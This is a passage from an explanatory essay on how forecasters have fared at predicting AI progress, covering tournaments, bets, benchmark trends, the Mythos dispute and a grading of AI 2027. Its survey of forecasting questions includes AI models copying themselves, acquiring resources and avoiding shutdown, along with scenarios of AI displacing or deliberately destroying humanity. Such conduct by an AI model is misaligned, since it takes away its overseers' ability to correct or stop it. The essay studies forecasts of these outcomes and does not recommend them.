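The superforecasters' first-stage estimates for the 2024 MATH score were very low, with a 95th percentile of 55%, which Minerva nearly reached two years early. Steinhardt thinks some of the experts may simply have heard about Minerva before the first stage closed. In the second stage, after at least one participant had cited the first year of Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate progress, the superforecasters raised their estimates, but not by enough.

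Steinhardt also found a fault in the experts' MATH forecast, which seems to have been only in the tail. Their median for 2024 was 80% and his was 80.7%, but their 95th percentile was 95% and his was 97.5%. In August 2023 the Metaculus crowd, with an extra year of information, gave a 15% chance that the score would exceed the experts' 95th percentile and a 7% chance that it would exceed his, compared with the intended 5%. He attributed his advantage to practice, since most beginners don't realize how wide a 95% interval has to be. The superforecasters' 95th percentile was even more likely to be exceeded, with a 25% chance on MATH and 50% on MMLU. However, these comparisons are between forecasts, and the probabilities in the table suggest that the eventual scores were less extreme, relative to both groups' forecasts, than the Metaculus crowd had expected.

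The participants' medians for AI may have been low partly because they expected companies' spending on training to grow slowly, and therefore expected slow progress on benchmarks. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their forecasts with estimates by Epoch AI. The superforecasters expected spending to grow by 6% to 11% a year and the experts by 6% to 20%, while Epoch AI's range was 34% to 91%. Spending takes between six and seven years to double at 11% a year, but less than two and a half years at 34%.

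Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The machines captured 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. So the AI results don't show that experts are better forecasters in general.

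Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The average individual in either group failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. This is partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everybody's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but even that didn't clearly beat the trend rule. The result supports Christiano's habit of starting from trends, though it doesn't test his view that competition keeps progress smooth.

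The Forecasting Research Institute also compared forecasters' short-term accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and found correlations that were all close to zero. This weakens the hope of settling the larger dispute with benchmark questions, though the 38 questions came from several fields and so measure skill at forecasting AI only roughly. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

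### Barnett and Besiroglu's bet

In April 2022, a post on the discussion site LessWrong claimed a greater than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu (2022) responded in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* by listing seven achievements and betting that at most one would happen by a deadline.

They offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026, and one person accepted, with each side staking $500. For a 2030 deadline, they staked $500 against another person's $1,500. They needed only a 25% chance of winning that second bet to break even, and Barnett said at the time that he expected to lose it.

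In a later comment, Barnett went through the list and found fault with nearly all of it.

| Achievement | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every MMLU subject | The trend already pointed to an average above 90% within a few years |
| A training run using 10³⁰ operations or $1 billion of hardware | Computing was doubling every six months, so another 3.5 years of the trend would do it |
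| Over 90% on MATH, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need only routine methods |
| Over 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming benchmark | Its tests sometimes accept wrong programs |
| Olympiad gold | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty |
| A robot that reliably washes and puts away dishes | Still a sound prediction |
| Tesla's self-driving making less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive farther than that in a lifetime, so the standard was not very high |

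Barnett did not look through the MATH problems until after Minerva's result. He had relied on other people's descriptions, including the benchmark creators' statements that it was difficult. He then lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to about 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. He conceded in March 2023, the week OpenAI released GPT-4, although he didn't think he had strictly lost yet. Besiroglu conceded that December.

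Barnett and Besiroglu would have lost the 2026 bet anyway, because they had underestimated progress in software, though not in robotics. The MATH record was 94.8% at the start of 2025, and Olympiad gold followed in July, under rules they had copied from Christiano. One reader noted in 2025 that all the benchmark and mathematics conditions had been met, but not the conditions for a dishwashing robot and a self-driving car.

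Their bet was also riskier than it looked. If the seven achievements were independent and had an average chance of 23% each, two or more would be about as likely as not to happen. Someone could therefore think every item on the list improbable and still be wrong to take the bet at even odds. The items were related, which changes the calculation, but a list like this still has to be judged as a whole.

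Some commenters fairly objected that people's reluctance to accept the bet would prove nothing, because money is worth little to anyone who expects a catastrophe before the payout. Others noted, also fairly, that believing in a 30% chance of extreme danger within seven years doesn't commit anyone to an even bet on the list. Barnett thought that AI could do very well on benchmarks long before it transformed the economy, so losing the bet did not refute his wider view.

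Barnett says two of his mistakes were failures to extend a trend. A gradualist who had extended the trends in MMLU scores and computing power would have declined the bet. Barnett's loss is therefore good evidence that his median forecast was too late, but very weak evidence that AI progresses in jumps.

In 2023 Barnett said that over two years he had moved his median date for AI that does very well on college exams from about 2030 to 2025, and his median for AI that radically transforms human life from about 2070 to 2047. He thought the single most likely date for the transformation was around 2034, but he kept a long tail of later dates, a possibility that participants in the 2021 dispute had hardly considered. In *Updating my AI timelines*, he explained that the tail allowed for coordinated delays, unrelated catastrophes and a 15% chance that he was fundamentally wrong.

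### Errors in both directions

In July 2021, an analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus found weak and inconclusive signs that the crowd had expected too much progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) cites it as background to a study of a later set of questions. Steinhardt's contest began a month after the 2021 analysis, and anyone who had used that analysis to correct the Hypermind forecasts would have lowered them and made them less accurate.

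By 2025 the errors were more mixed. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes a survey of 421 people that ran from the end of November 2024 to 20 January 2025, during which OpenAI announced o3, a model with unusually high scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the forecasts with the results. Respondents expected the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, to reach 88%, but it reached 81%. They underestimated progress on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. These look more like ordinary errors around a reasonable median than like the misses of 2022.

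One respondent who later graded his own answers had somewhat overestimated how much the public would care about AI and far underestimated revenue. He had expected AI companies' annualized revenue to grow from about $4.5 billion to $17 billion, but it reached $30.5 billion. He suspected that the organizers' starting figure was too low and that the true one was about $6.4 billion. If so, revenue grew a little under fivefold instead of nearly sevenfold, and part of his error came from the data he was given.

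Experts may still be too cautious about what AI can do. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a panel of 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, who answer new questions roughly once a month. Their median forecast for AI's score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark, was 14%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of those problems, though that set may not be typical of the whole benchmark.

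The panel also forecast the length of the tasks AI systems would be able to complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the best measured result had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes by May. The median will be right only if the record rises by about 10% in the last seven months of the year. Both forecasts look low, though both are for benchmarks that depend heavily on programming skill.

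## The search for near-term questions among people who disagree about AI risk

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for questions through conversation and had no agreed way to tell good ones from bad ones. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute searched more systematically, with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI will destroy humanity. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The participants disagreed about risk, and sudden jumps are only one part of that, since someone who expects smooth progress can still fear where it leads.

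### Who took part

The institute wanted to know why its 2022 tournament had changed so few minds about AI. Some readers of the results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly taken in the arguments for worrying. For a new project, the institute recruited eleven skeptics and eleven concerned participants. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to put the chance of a catastrophe above 10%. It began its search for them with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

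Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read, argued on a forum, and talked in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarize the other's view. They also forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. At the end, the most worried skeptic (2%) was still below the least worried concerned participant (2.4%). Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them cited the attention that politicians and the public had started paying to AI risk that spring, not the skeptics' arguments.

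Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of the gap between the groups. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the best arguments on both sides, each group's summary of the other's case closely matched what the other group wrote. The researchers acknowledge that a deeper kind of understanding might take longer.

### How the institute rated a question

Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas, and staff turned the most promising into 37 forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of the other four. All but one had a deadline in 2030.

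For each question, participants gave the chance that the answer would be "yes" and the chance of catastrophe if it was. The institute calculated the forecast for a "no" from these, because the forecasts for "yes" and "no", weighted by the chance of each answer, must average to the person's overall forecast. For example, suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the chance of a "yes" at 35%, and would raise the 20% to 28% after a "yes". Their forecast after a "no" must then be about 15.7%, since 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%.

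The first rating, called the value of information, measures how far the answer would move one person on average. Let u be the overall forecast, c the chance of a yes, and u₁ and u₀ the forecasts after a yes and a no. The value is

c D(u₁‖u) + (1 − c) D(u₀‖u),

where D is the relative entropy used earlier to count how many predictions it takes to separate two forecasters. In the example it comes to 0.015 bits. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.72 bits, so the question supplies about 2% of the maximum.

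The second rating, the value of discrimination, measures how much closer the answer to a question would bring two people's views. The institute calculated it for all 121 pairings of a skeptic with a concerned participant. One pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael, considered whether, by the end of 2030, evaluators would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

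| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave a yes 15% and Yael gave it 31.5%. The institute combined these into 22.2% by taking the geometric mean of their odds. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, which is 1 point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues report a reduction of 5.35%, because they measure the gap with relative entropy instead of points. (They also give the new gap as 21.48 points, apparently by applying the 5.35% to the original 22.7.)

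The expected gap narrows only because the answer might be no, since a yes would push the two further apart. The amount of narrowing also depends on whose probability of a yes is used. The expected gap is still 22.7 points using Yael's 31.5% but falls to 20.9 using Blake's 15%.

Because each person's forecasts must average out in this way, if two people agree on how likely a yes is, the gap between them in percentage points will on average be at least as large after the answer as it is today. A question can bring people closer, on average, only if they disagree about its answer. Christiano and Yudkowsky expected much the same things of the next few years, so they had little chance of finding such a question.

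For a near-term question to narrow a disagreement about AI risk, the two people must expect different answers but broadly agree on what each answer would mean. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary pair who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and 40%. Both think catastrophe is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise, but the first gives such growth a 1% chance and the second 44%. Learning whether the growth happened would remove over 99% of their disagreement. The real participants found no question that came close to removing that much of theirs.

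### The best and worst questions

The table gives each group's median chance of a yes, and the expected change in disagreement for the median pair.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptics | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 5.4% less |
| A robot assembles a detailed model car from written instructions | 20% | 5% | 2.8% less |
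| The computing needed for a record benchmark score drops 100-fold within a month | 15% | 2% | 1.4% less |
| US rules require testing of AI systems before release | 80% | 10% | Almost none |
| AI reliably writes over 10,000 lines of code without bugs | 65% | 70% | 1.0% more |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 20% | 3% | 10.3% more |

The question about evaluators names METR, an organization then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In its long or short version, it was the best question for 49 of the 121 pairs. A no would lower the median concerned participant's risk estimate from 25% to 22.8%, and a yes would raise the median skeptic's from 0.1% to 1%. The skeptic's tenfold rise would close less than one percentage point of the gap, and the median skeptic gave a yes only a 1% chance.

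The question about a 100-fold drop in computing is the closest to the dispute about jumps. The concerned group's median probability for the drop was 7.5 times the skeptics', so if it happened, the concerned group's forecast would score 2.9 bits better. Nearly everyone thought the drop would be a bad sign, because AI would probably have had to find extraordinary ways to improve its own efficiency. Yet it would raise the concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe only from 25% to 32%, and the skeptics' from 0.1% to 0.3%, so even one very large jump would leave most of their disagreement in place.

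On the question about US testing rules, the concerned group's median forecast was 80% and the skeptics' was 10%. Yudkowsky had thought such questions very hard to find. A yes would favor the concerned group by 8 to 1, and a no would favor the skeptics by 4.5 to 1. But neither answer would change the median participant's forecast of catastrophe in either group, so the result would show which group understood American politics better without settling their dispute about AI risk.

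Progress in AI's abilities was also a poor test, partly because the groups expected similar things. The skeptics gave AI a 20% chance of solving at least one of a list of famous mathematical problems by 2030, higher than the concerned group's 10%. A solution would not change the median skeptic's estimate of the risk, and would barely change the median concerned participant's.

The question that would drive the groups furthest apart is whether three of five alignment researchers will halve their risk estimates. Three of the five (Christiano, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) took part in the EfficientZero exchange. If three did halve their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, while seven of the nine skeptics who answered wouldn't change theirs. The skeptics would learn most from superforecasters changing their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think that participants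 took such changes as signs of new evidence, and that each group trusted only people who reasoned as it did to recognize good evidence.

### Disagreement about the long run

Both groups expected AI to outperform people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned group. They disagreed about how soon AI would then displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Skeptics argued that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might decide not to use the most powerful systems widely.

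The institute also asked about a longer list of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, a halving of the population, and very low human well-being.

| When one of them happens | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median. The groups put the total risk over a thousand years at 30% and 40%, so much of their disagreement about these outcomes is about timing. But some of the agreement comes from the longer list of outcomes. The groups' medians for AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100 were still 0.02% and 12%.

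These forecasts rested on different ways of reasoning about events without precedent, which one concerned participant called "default-success" and "default-failure". Skeptics tended to list what must go wrong for humanity to die out. If five things must go wrong, each with a 25% chance given the ones before, the chance of extinction is about 0.1%. Concerned participants tended to list what must go right for humanity to survive. If three things must go right, each with a 91% chance, the chance of failure is about 25%. These invented numbers reproduce the two groups' medians at the start of the project, and none of them looks unreasonable by itself.

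*Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests an exercise that might help here, in which one person takes the structure of another's model and fills in their own probabilities. A skeptic who worked through the list of things that must go right would have to say which ones they consider nearly certain.

This part of the dispute also involves whether AI will progress in jumps. Skeptics relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. When asked for the skeptics' best arguments, a concerned participant wrote that smooth progress might prevent a catastrophe by default, because the most advanced AI would exist alongside others nearly as capable, many with reasons to keep the existing order.

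Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that any single near-term question accounts for about 5% to 10% of the disagreement. They attribute most of the rest to long-run expectations and general views of how the world works, but don't estimate how much each contributes.

### Poor questions or a short horizon

The weak results have several possible explanations, which the study can't fully separate. One is the early deadline, since the questions cover less than eight of the 77 years to 2100. Another is that the skeptics' forecasts were so low that they couldn't be expected to change much. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to learning something that would raise it above 1%.

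A later deadline would not have been enough, though. The one question that ran past 2030 asked whether world output would grow more than 15% in some year by 2070. The concerned group's median was 43% and the skeptics' was 2%, so growth that fast would favor the concerned group's forecast by more than 20 to 1. It was the most informative question for the concerned group, providing about 9% of the maximum possible information. Even so, learning the answer was expected to increase the median pair's disagreement about catastrophe by 5%. Across both groups, ten people thought such growth would mean more risk, eight thought it would mean less, and four saw no difference. Some took it as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as proof that people could control AI well enough to profit from it.

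There is also good reason to doubt the ratings. One question was about two disasters caused by AI, the second larger than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant would have raised their forecast of catastrophe to 37% if both disasters happened. After about an hour on nearly the same question, the median was 17%, below the group's starting point. The ratings of most questions were also too close together to rank reliably with a sample of 22.

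Even the best question was worded ambiguously. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether avoiding shutdown meant only that surviving copies could start new ones, or that an AI could break into secure computing clusters, which is much harder. Two participants could give different forecasts simply because they imagined different events.

Participants may also be bad at predicting their own reactions. Concerned participants often said that specific policies would hardly affect their forecasts, but three of them lowered those forecasts within two months when politicians began to take the subject seriously. The group's median fell by 5 points in that time, more than twice the drop it expected from a "no" on the METR question. Real events might therefore narrow the gap more than the ratings imply, especially if several surprises came together. The institute did not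 ask about combinations. The median reductions for all the questions that brought people closer add up to roughly a fifth of the disagreement, but this total ignores overlaps and the questions that pushed people apart.

The study is good evidence that no single question its participants considered would have settled their dispute by 2030, but weaker evidence that near-term predictions can't settle it at all. Better benchmarks alone would probably not help, because the participants often agreed about what AI would be able to do but disagreed about what that implied.

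A companion study, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), had a similar aim but asked experts to build branching sets of questions about AI risk, each chosen for how much its answer would reveal. It came out five months after the adversarial collaboration but was not a follow-up, since the work ran from May 2022 to October 2023. According to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), the study involved 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalists, and the site opened the four most informative questions to public forecasts.

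The questions in the 2023 project can resolve "yes" at any time, but "no" only at the deadline. Most of the narrowing of disagreement expected from the METR question depends on a "no", which cannot come before 31 December 2030.

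## Whether AI progress since 2024 has followed a trend or jumped

The gradualist and jump views also differ about ordinary progress, and results since early 2024 let us test that part of the dispute without waiting for 2030. On the broadest measures, progress sped up during 2024 and has since stayed close to a steeper trend line. On some individual tests, scores rose from near zero to most of the maximum within months.

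### A steeper line on Epoch AI's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward, roughly 90% faster. Even GPT-4 was close to the earlier trend, with a score of 125.8 a year after GPT-3.5 scored 118.6 in March 2022, though estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain.

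A newer analysis by Epoch AI divides the models by type instead of by date. It separates reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, from the rest. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Since then the record among reasoning models has risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for other models.

The faster pace has been steady. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April 2026, and Epoch AI's page *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a score of 167 for OpenAI's next record-setting model, Astra, in September. That is a rise of 5.3 points in 133 days, between the 5.1 expected at 14 points a year and the 5.5 expected at 15. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to models released up to June, predicted 165.3 for the day Astra came out, with a 90% interval from 162.0 to 170.8. Astra therefore reached its score about six weeks earlier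 than the line predicted. Over such short periods, however, the measured pace depends on the starting point. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had raised the record only to 162.5 in June, and the pace from there to Astra was 19 points a year.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared forecasts from eight curves, including a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, scored its predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. On three of four measures, the best predictions came from giving reasoning models a separate straight line, which started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well.

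The comparison was not entirely fair, because nobody fitting curves in June 2024 would have known to treat reasoning models separately. The three measures also lean toward programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so companies can train models more easily. The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

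### Task lengths beyond the range of the test

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put the doubling time at about 196 days over the whole period since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. Task length grows by a factor of 3.6 a year at the slower pace and 17 at the faster one. The difference between growth before 2024 and growth since is larger than this, because the 196-day figure includes the faster period.

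The 89-day doubling time may be somewhat too short. In March 2026, METR corrected its values for recent models, lowering them by up to 20%, and later estimates put the doubling time closer to four months. The size of the acceleration also depends on where one splits the series. Epoch AI splits it in October 2024 and finds that progress became only 40% faster.

METR then ran out of tasks hard enough to measure the newest models. It measured a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, and "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months later. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. In two months, a 12-hour horizon would grow to 19 hours if it doubled every 89 days, or to 17 hours if it doubled every four months. A model exactly on trend would therefore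 have exceeded 16 hours, but so would a model that could do a month's work, so the measurement can't show whether Mythos was a jump.

### Sudden rises on single tests

ARC-AGI-3 tests AI systems in unfamiliar game-like environments where they must work out the rules themselves. People can solve all of the environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5% (*ARC-AGI-3*). By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the same standard software around the model.

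A rise like this can come from steady improvement. Epoch AI's report uses a common model of test scores, in which the chance that a system answers a question correctly is

σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates weak systems from strong ones. Suppose a is 1, the difficulty is five units above today's ability, and ability rises by one unit every month. The score starts at 0.7% and then goes to 2%, 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73% and 88% in the following months. It gains only about four points in the first three months and later gains more than 20 points in a single month, although ability rises at the same rate throughout.

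Converting a score into log-odds reverses the formula. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure, and they would rise linearly with ability if all the questions were equally hard.

| ARC-AGI-3, standard software | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 0.5% | −5.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, 24 July | 30.2% | −0.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | 62.7% | 0.5 |

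The log-odds rose about 1.1 a month in the first interval and 1.0 a month in the second, which is close to a straight line. But there are only three scores, and none predates the test, so they can't show whether this pace was a change from the earlier pace.

The ARC-AGI-3 log-odds also fit the index badly, so the threshold explains the shape of the rise better than its speed. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 the index rose 6.6 points and the log-odds rose 4.5, but between Opus 5 and Astra the index rose 5.4 points and the log-odds only 1.4. Whatever ARC-AGI-3 measures improved much faster than general ability at first, perhaps because companies started working on the test once they could see it.

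The software around a model also affects its score. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a setup that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. Anyone comparing 0.5% with 99.9% would be counting a change of software as progress.

As in the argument over perplexity, even a forecaster with a perfect graph of ability would have needed to know how hard the test was. A score of 0.5% in March 2026 gave little indication of whether a score of 50% was five months or five years away.

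### What a combined index can hide

An index has the opposite weakness, because a real jump in one area can barely change it. Epoch AI's index combines 37 benchmarks, according to Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* A leap of 62 points on one benchmark would raise a plain average of them by only 1.7 points. Epoch AI instead estimates a single underlying ability to fit all of a model's scores, but a leap on one test still counts mostly as an exception.

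Another problem is that a benchmark can't measure further improvement once a model gets nearly everything right, so the estimate depends on the few hard tests left. Summarizing Anthropic's figures in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, hugobowne notes that most of the benchmarks behind Mythos Preview's score were below its level, which made the score less certain.

### A change of slope or a jump

On the usual measure of a discontinuity, the arrival of reasoning models was a small one. Epoch AI's two lines are about 4.7 points apart in September 2024, which is about nine months of progress at the earlier pace and far below the ten years that AI Impacts required. The steeper slope then widened the gap. The old line would have reached only about 145 by September 2026, and Astra, at 167, was almost three and a half years ahead of it. However, no single model had beaten the previous record by more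 than about a year's progress at the old pace.

Forecasters who allow a bend in the trend but no jump will also date the change differently. The two lines meet around February 2024 when extended backward. This may be why Epoch AI, in its first analysis, dated the acceleration to April, five months before anyone could use a reasoning model.

The change in slope is therefore not a discontinuity as this dispute defines one, because no single advance was worth many years of progress. It still matters a great deal to anyone who forecasts by extending trends. Christiano expects growth to speed up as AI improves AI, so the 2024 acceleration doesn't refute his view, but neither he nor Yudkowsky made a numerical prediction of it.

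For the period to be a fair test, each side would have needed to predict at least two things in early 2024: whether any new record would beat the previous one by more than three years of progress at the recent pace, and how much the pace itself would change, if at all. No record beat the previous one by that much. The largest step came when o1-mini beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet's record, set 12 weeks earlier, by 6.6 points, or about a year's progress at the old pace. If a gradualist had given a three-year step a 3% chance and a jump forecaster had given it 15%, its absence would favor the gradualist by 1.14 to 1, or about a fifth of a bit of evidence.

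The second question would have needed a careful resolution rule. If it had asked whether the pace would at least double, the answer would be yes under Epoch AI's newer analysis (from 6 points to 14) and no under its earlier one (from 8 to 15). An acceleration also favors whichever forecaster gave it the higher probability, who may not have been the jump forecaster.

The record supports Christiano's picture of a crowded field. OpenAI introduced reasoning models, but by January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released one that scored higher than OpenAI's o1-mini. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted about three and a half months.

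### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws alarmed many people, and METR's result alarmed more. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used a graph by the writer Ramez Naam to argue that Mythos was not far off trend on Epoch AI's index. Todd found about six months' worth of progress in two months on Anthropic's own version of the index.

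Both claims rest on the same scores. Anthropic's version of the index includes hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its numbers aren't directly comparable with the public ones. Naam had converted them to Epoch AI's scale, which gave Mythos about 161, and Todd heard that even this was slightly too high. A straight line fitted to reasoning models' record scores up to March 2026, before Mythos, rises 13.4 points a year and gives 158.8 for early April, which puts Mythos about two months ahead of the line. As far as anyone can tell from a converted score, Marcus was right about the index.

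Mythos's lead was larger on Anthropic's own scale. Anthropic later put it 5.8 points above a line that rises 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead. The company had also calculated a slope ratio, which divides the pace of progress after a chosen model by the pace before it. The ratio was 1.9 with Claude Opus 4.5 as the chosen model and 4.3 with Opus 4.6. The 4.3 figure depends on Mythos alone, because no other model came after Opus 4.6.

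Todd considered four explanations. The result might be a fluke, or Anthropic might have trained an unusually large model, which it couldn't keep doing at the same rate. AI might be learning general skills that make long tasks much easier, or it might be making Anthropic's researchers so productive that progress was speeding up. He favored the first two. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large. He estimated that AI had sped up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.2, too little to explain the result.

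Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was smaller and almost exactly on the old line, as Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. This supports the explanation that the previous model was above the line because of its size. If a new idea had improved all of Anthropic's models, Opus 4.7 should have been above the line too. A gradualist would expect that a company could gain a lead of a few months by spending much more.

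Todd also named some tests in advance, which few others in the argument did. He estimated that Mythos would complete six-hour tasks 80% of the time. By May, the best measured result for any model at that success rate was 3 hours and 6 minutes, about half his estimate. That was still about three times what Opus 4.6 had managed in February, an increase that would take nearly five months at a doubling time of 89 days. His other main test was whether the next one or two big releases would be above trend on the public index. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 2.3 points above the pre-Mythos trend line and Claude Fable 5 scored 1.4 points above it, which put them about two months and one month ahead. Both results suggest that progress was slightly faster but did not jump ahead by even half a year.

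Marcus objected that success half the time is a low bar and that METR tests only software work. These are good reasons to doubt that Mythos could replace an engineer, but they don't show whether progress was sudden, since the measure requiring 80% success also rose quickly. He also guessed that Mythos would complete less than 20%, and perhaps less than 10%, of the jobs in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of paid online work. This guess can be checked, though he gave no probability for it.

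The best evidence for a jump comes from outside the indexes. *The Epoch Brief* reports that 21 notable organizations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos. Christiano had predicted that no measure people were already tracking would jump, and this looks like an exception. But the count reflects effort as well as ability. Anthropic had given the model to a group of partners to search for flaws, and a large search with an ordinary improvement in tools would also have raised the number. The evidence is also weaker because Epoch AI chose the organizations and the measure in hindsight, after the model appeared.

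### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI automating its own research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. Co-author Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that this timeline was similar to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing.

The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each quantitative prediction, it calculated how fast reality had moved compared with the AI 2027 scenario. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

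| | Scenario | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Scores on SWE-bench Verified had started at 72%, so AI made only about a fifth of the predicted gain. The last row is the most relevant to Christiano and Yudkowsky's disagreement. The team had expected one company to pull ahead, but competition kept the leaders closer together.

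The 65% figure depends on the method of averaging. Averaging all 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concern computing power, so the team preferred to average over categories. The grade for task length is even less certain. Progress was 104% as fast as in the team's forecasting model, but only 66% as fast as on a graph the team had published, which contained an error.

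Later evidence fits the scenario somewhat better. In a reply published by Second Thoughts, one of the graders wrote that revenue had moved further ahead of the forecast since the grading and that valuations looked about on track. He attributed the very low grade for AI's effect on research mostly to a change in the team's estimate of where that effect had started. The scenario's path for task length still looks too steep. It implies that by the end of 2026 AI will complete tasks about three working weeks long 80% of the time. Reaching that from three hours in May would take more than five doublings in under eight months, or one every six weeks.

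If the 65% pace continued, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing and staff. A slower pace mostly shows that the scenario's dates were too early. It can't show whether the takeoff will be sudden, because the scenario puts the sudden part in 2027. The scenario also gives only one path, without probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Bayes factor from it. The team doubts that anyone will know by the end of 2026 whether a takeoff will begin in 2027.

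### Intermediate predictions for early 2027

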